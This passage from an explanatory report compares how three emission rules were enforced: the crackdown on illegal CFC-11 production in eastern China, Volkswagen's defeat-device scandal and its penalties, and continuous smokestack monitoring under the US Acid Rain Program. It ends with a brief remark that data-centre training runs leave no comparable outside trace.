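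The ministry then turned to the raw material for CFC-11, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese companies produced, as a by-product of other chemicals. Their plants were large and fixed, while the hidden factories that made CFC-11 could move often. From June 2019 officials watched the carbon tetrachloride plants every day, and the ministry ordered producers to install meters that report their output online. Ten manufacturers of a related gas also set up a fund that paid informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

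In the first criminal case, a court found that Minghe Thermal Insulation had used 849.5 tons of CFC-11 in three years. The court fined the company 700,000 yuan and jailed its head, and the authorities recovered more than 1.4 million yuan of profit, according to Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case*. With only the financial penalties, using CFC-11 would still have been profitable on average if the risk of punishment was below about 67%, so the prison sentence was an important part of the penalty.

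### The fall in emissions

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, in one year. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found a matching fall in eastern China in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, presents both results together in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

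| Period | World, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, from 2018 to 2019. The drop is more certain than either year's level, even though the yearly error margins overlap. Those margins mostly reflect uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air, and an error in that lifetime would shift every year's estimate in the same direction.

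Enforcement is the most likely cause of the fall in CFC emissions. Emissions were back to their old level before the end of 2019, too early for the pandemic to explain the fall. But emissions of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have begun before the publicity of May 2018. Other regions accounted for part of the global fall, and the cause there is unknown.

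The new foam will keep leaking gas for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the gas stored in products. They expect limited damage to the ozone layer if production stays low. According to the University of Bristol, the parties to the Protocol have since begun planning more monitoring stations in regions that existing ones do not cover.

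### Volkswagen's test software

Software in a car can easily detect an official emissions test, because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected these conditions and switched the pollution controls fully on. The software, which regulators call a defeat device, turned the controls down on the road.

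The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The US limit was 0.07 grams per mile. Meeting it all the time would have used more fuel and worn out parts in some models, and made drivers of others refill a tank of cleaning fluid more often.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European governments that diesels could meet strict American limits. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot and a tube over the exhaust pipe. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Gregory Thompson and colleagues reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit, so neither the equipment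 nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers. Together, the results made a mechanical fault unlikely but did not prove that anyone had cheated.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to update their software. The company later admitted in its plea agreement that the update also helped the cars recognise a test, by checking whether the steering wheel was turning. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels for sale. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials part of the truth, against his supervisors' instructions. The company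 admitted using the defeat device on 3 September.

The EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015. Days later Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The final count for the United States was about 590,000.

### Penalties for the company and its staff

Volkswagen has never published how much it saved. If proper emissions controls would have cost an extra $300 a car, it saved about $177 million on the cars it sold in the United States and $3.3 billion worldwide. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion, most of it in the United States, which had about 5% of the cars.

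| Authority and year | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US civil settlement, 2016 | Volkswagen | Up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners |
| US criminal plea and civil penalties, 2017 | Volkswagen | $4.3 billion |
| Braunschweig prosecutors, 2018 | Volkswagen | €1 billion |
| US court, 2017 | James Liang, engineer | 40 months in prison |
| US court, 2017 | Oliver Schmidt, manager | Seven years in prison |
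| Munich court, 2023 | Rupert Stadler, former head of Audi | 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million |
| Braunschweig court, 2025 | Four former managers and engineers | Two prison terms, the longer four and a half years, and two suspended ones |

A gain of $177 million is not worth even a 1% risk of $19 billion in American penalties. The managers may have thought the risk was lower, because the official test was the only one regulators routinely ran on new cars. They may also have expected a much smaller penalty. In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines had settled a similar case for a total of about $1 billion, of which only $83 million was a civil fine.

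That earlier case should have warned regulators that software could detect a test. It led to better portable equipment and to road tests of trucks, but regulators still approved passenger cars on the laboratory result alone. After 2015 European governments tested other makers' diesels on the road and found many that also emitted several times the limit. These cars were not always illegal, because some makers relied on a clause that let them reduce emission controls to protect the engine. Since 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass a road test as well.

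American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive until the scandal, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies the charges.

### Monitors in American smokestacks

Power companies seldom broke the limits of the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990. Coal plants release sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in rain. Congress set a national limit of roughly half the industry's 1980 emissions and divided it into allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not.

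Every large plant had to install chimney monitors that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow rate of the flue gas. Multiplying the two gives the plant's hourly emissions. A plant that releases 100 million cubic feet of flue gas an hour at 500 parts per million of sulphur dioxide emits about 8,300 pounds of it, or just over four tons. The plant sends these figures to the EPA, which compares the year's total with the allowances in the plant's account.

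A plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions owed $2,000 for each excess ton, a sum that rose with inflation, and lost an allowance for the following year. The EPA did not have to prove intent or negotiate the amount. Allowances mostly cost between $100 and $200 in the 1990s. At $150, a company would have gained by not buying one only if its risk of paying the penalty was below 7.5%, and with a monitor running every hour, the risk was close to 100%.

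In 1995, the programme's first year, every plant complied, and together they emitted 39% less than their allowances permitted. In later years a few plants exceeded their allowances and paid penalties. Compliance was cheaper than Congress had expected, partly because railways had cut the price of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, so the programme never showed whether the monitors would work when plants had a lot to gain from cheating.

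The power companies own the monitors and could falsify the readings, but the rules prevent much of this. Plants must check their monitors daily against gas of known concentration, and testers compare them with separate instruments at least once a year. If a monitor stops working for long, the EPA's method assumes high emissions for the missing hours, so a company loses by switching it off. Outsiders can also check the results by satellite. Vitali Fioletov and colleagues (2011) found that satellite readings near the largest American coal plants fell by about 40% between 2005–2007 and 2008–2010, while the plants' own monitors showed a fall of 46%.

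Similar monitors were less reliable in China. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared the sulphur dioxide emissions that Chinese power plants reported with satellite readings after the government tightened its limits in 2014. The two agreed fairly well where the new limits were moderate, but where the limits were strictest, plants reported large cuts that the satellite did not detect. Some managers had probably falsified the figures, as auditors paid by factories had done in Gujarat.

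### Public support and the reach of outside measurement

These rules had far more public support than Prohibition did. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined it. Congress passed the 1990 acid rain law by large majorities. Volkswagen had advertised its cars as "clean diesel", and many customers sued over the deception. These cases are therefore a better test of monitoring than of what happens when people think a rule is illegitimate.

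The CFC ban met some open opposition. Arizona passed a law in 1995 to legalise CFC production within the state, but the federal ban still applied and no factory seems to have opened. An industry representative compared the black market in CFCs to Prohibition. But American juries and state police did not abandon the CFC ban the way many had abandoned Prohibition. Most drivers could comply with the ban by paying a few hundred dollars once.

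In both cases, outsiders could measure the regulated gas directly. CFC-11 escapes into air that crosses borders, and anyone can rent a Volkswagen and test its exhaust on the road. A data centre releases no gas that would identify a training run, and its power use shows only that the chips are busy.

South Korea and Japan could also sample air from Shandong without Beijing's consent, which would matter more for a rule that the violator's government rejected. Closing the factories still required Chinese police and inspectors. Beijing sent them partly because it had accepted the treaty and had taken money from the treaty's fund to shut its legal CFC plants early.
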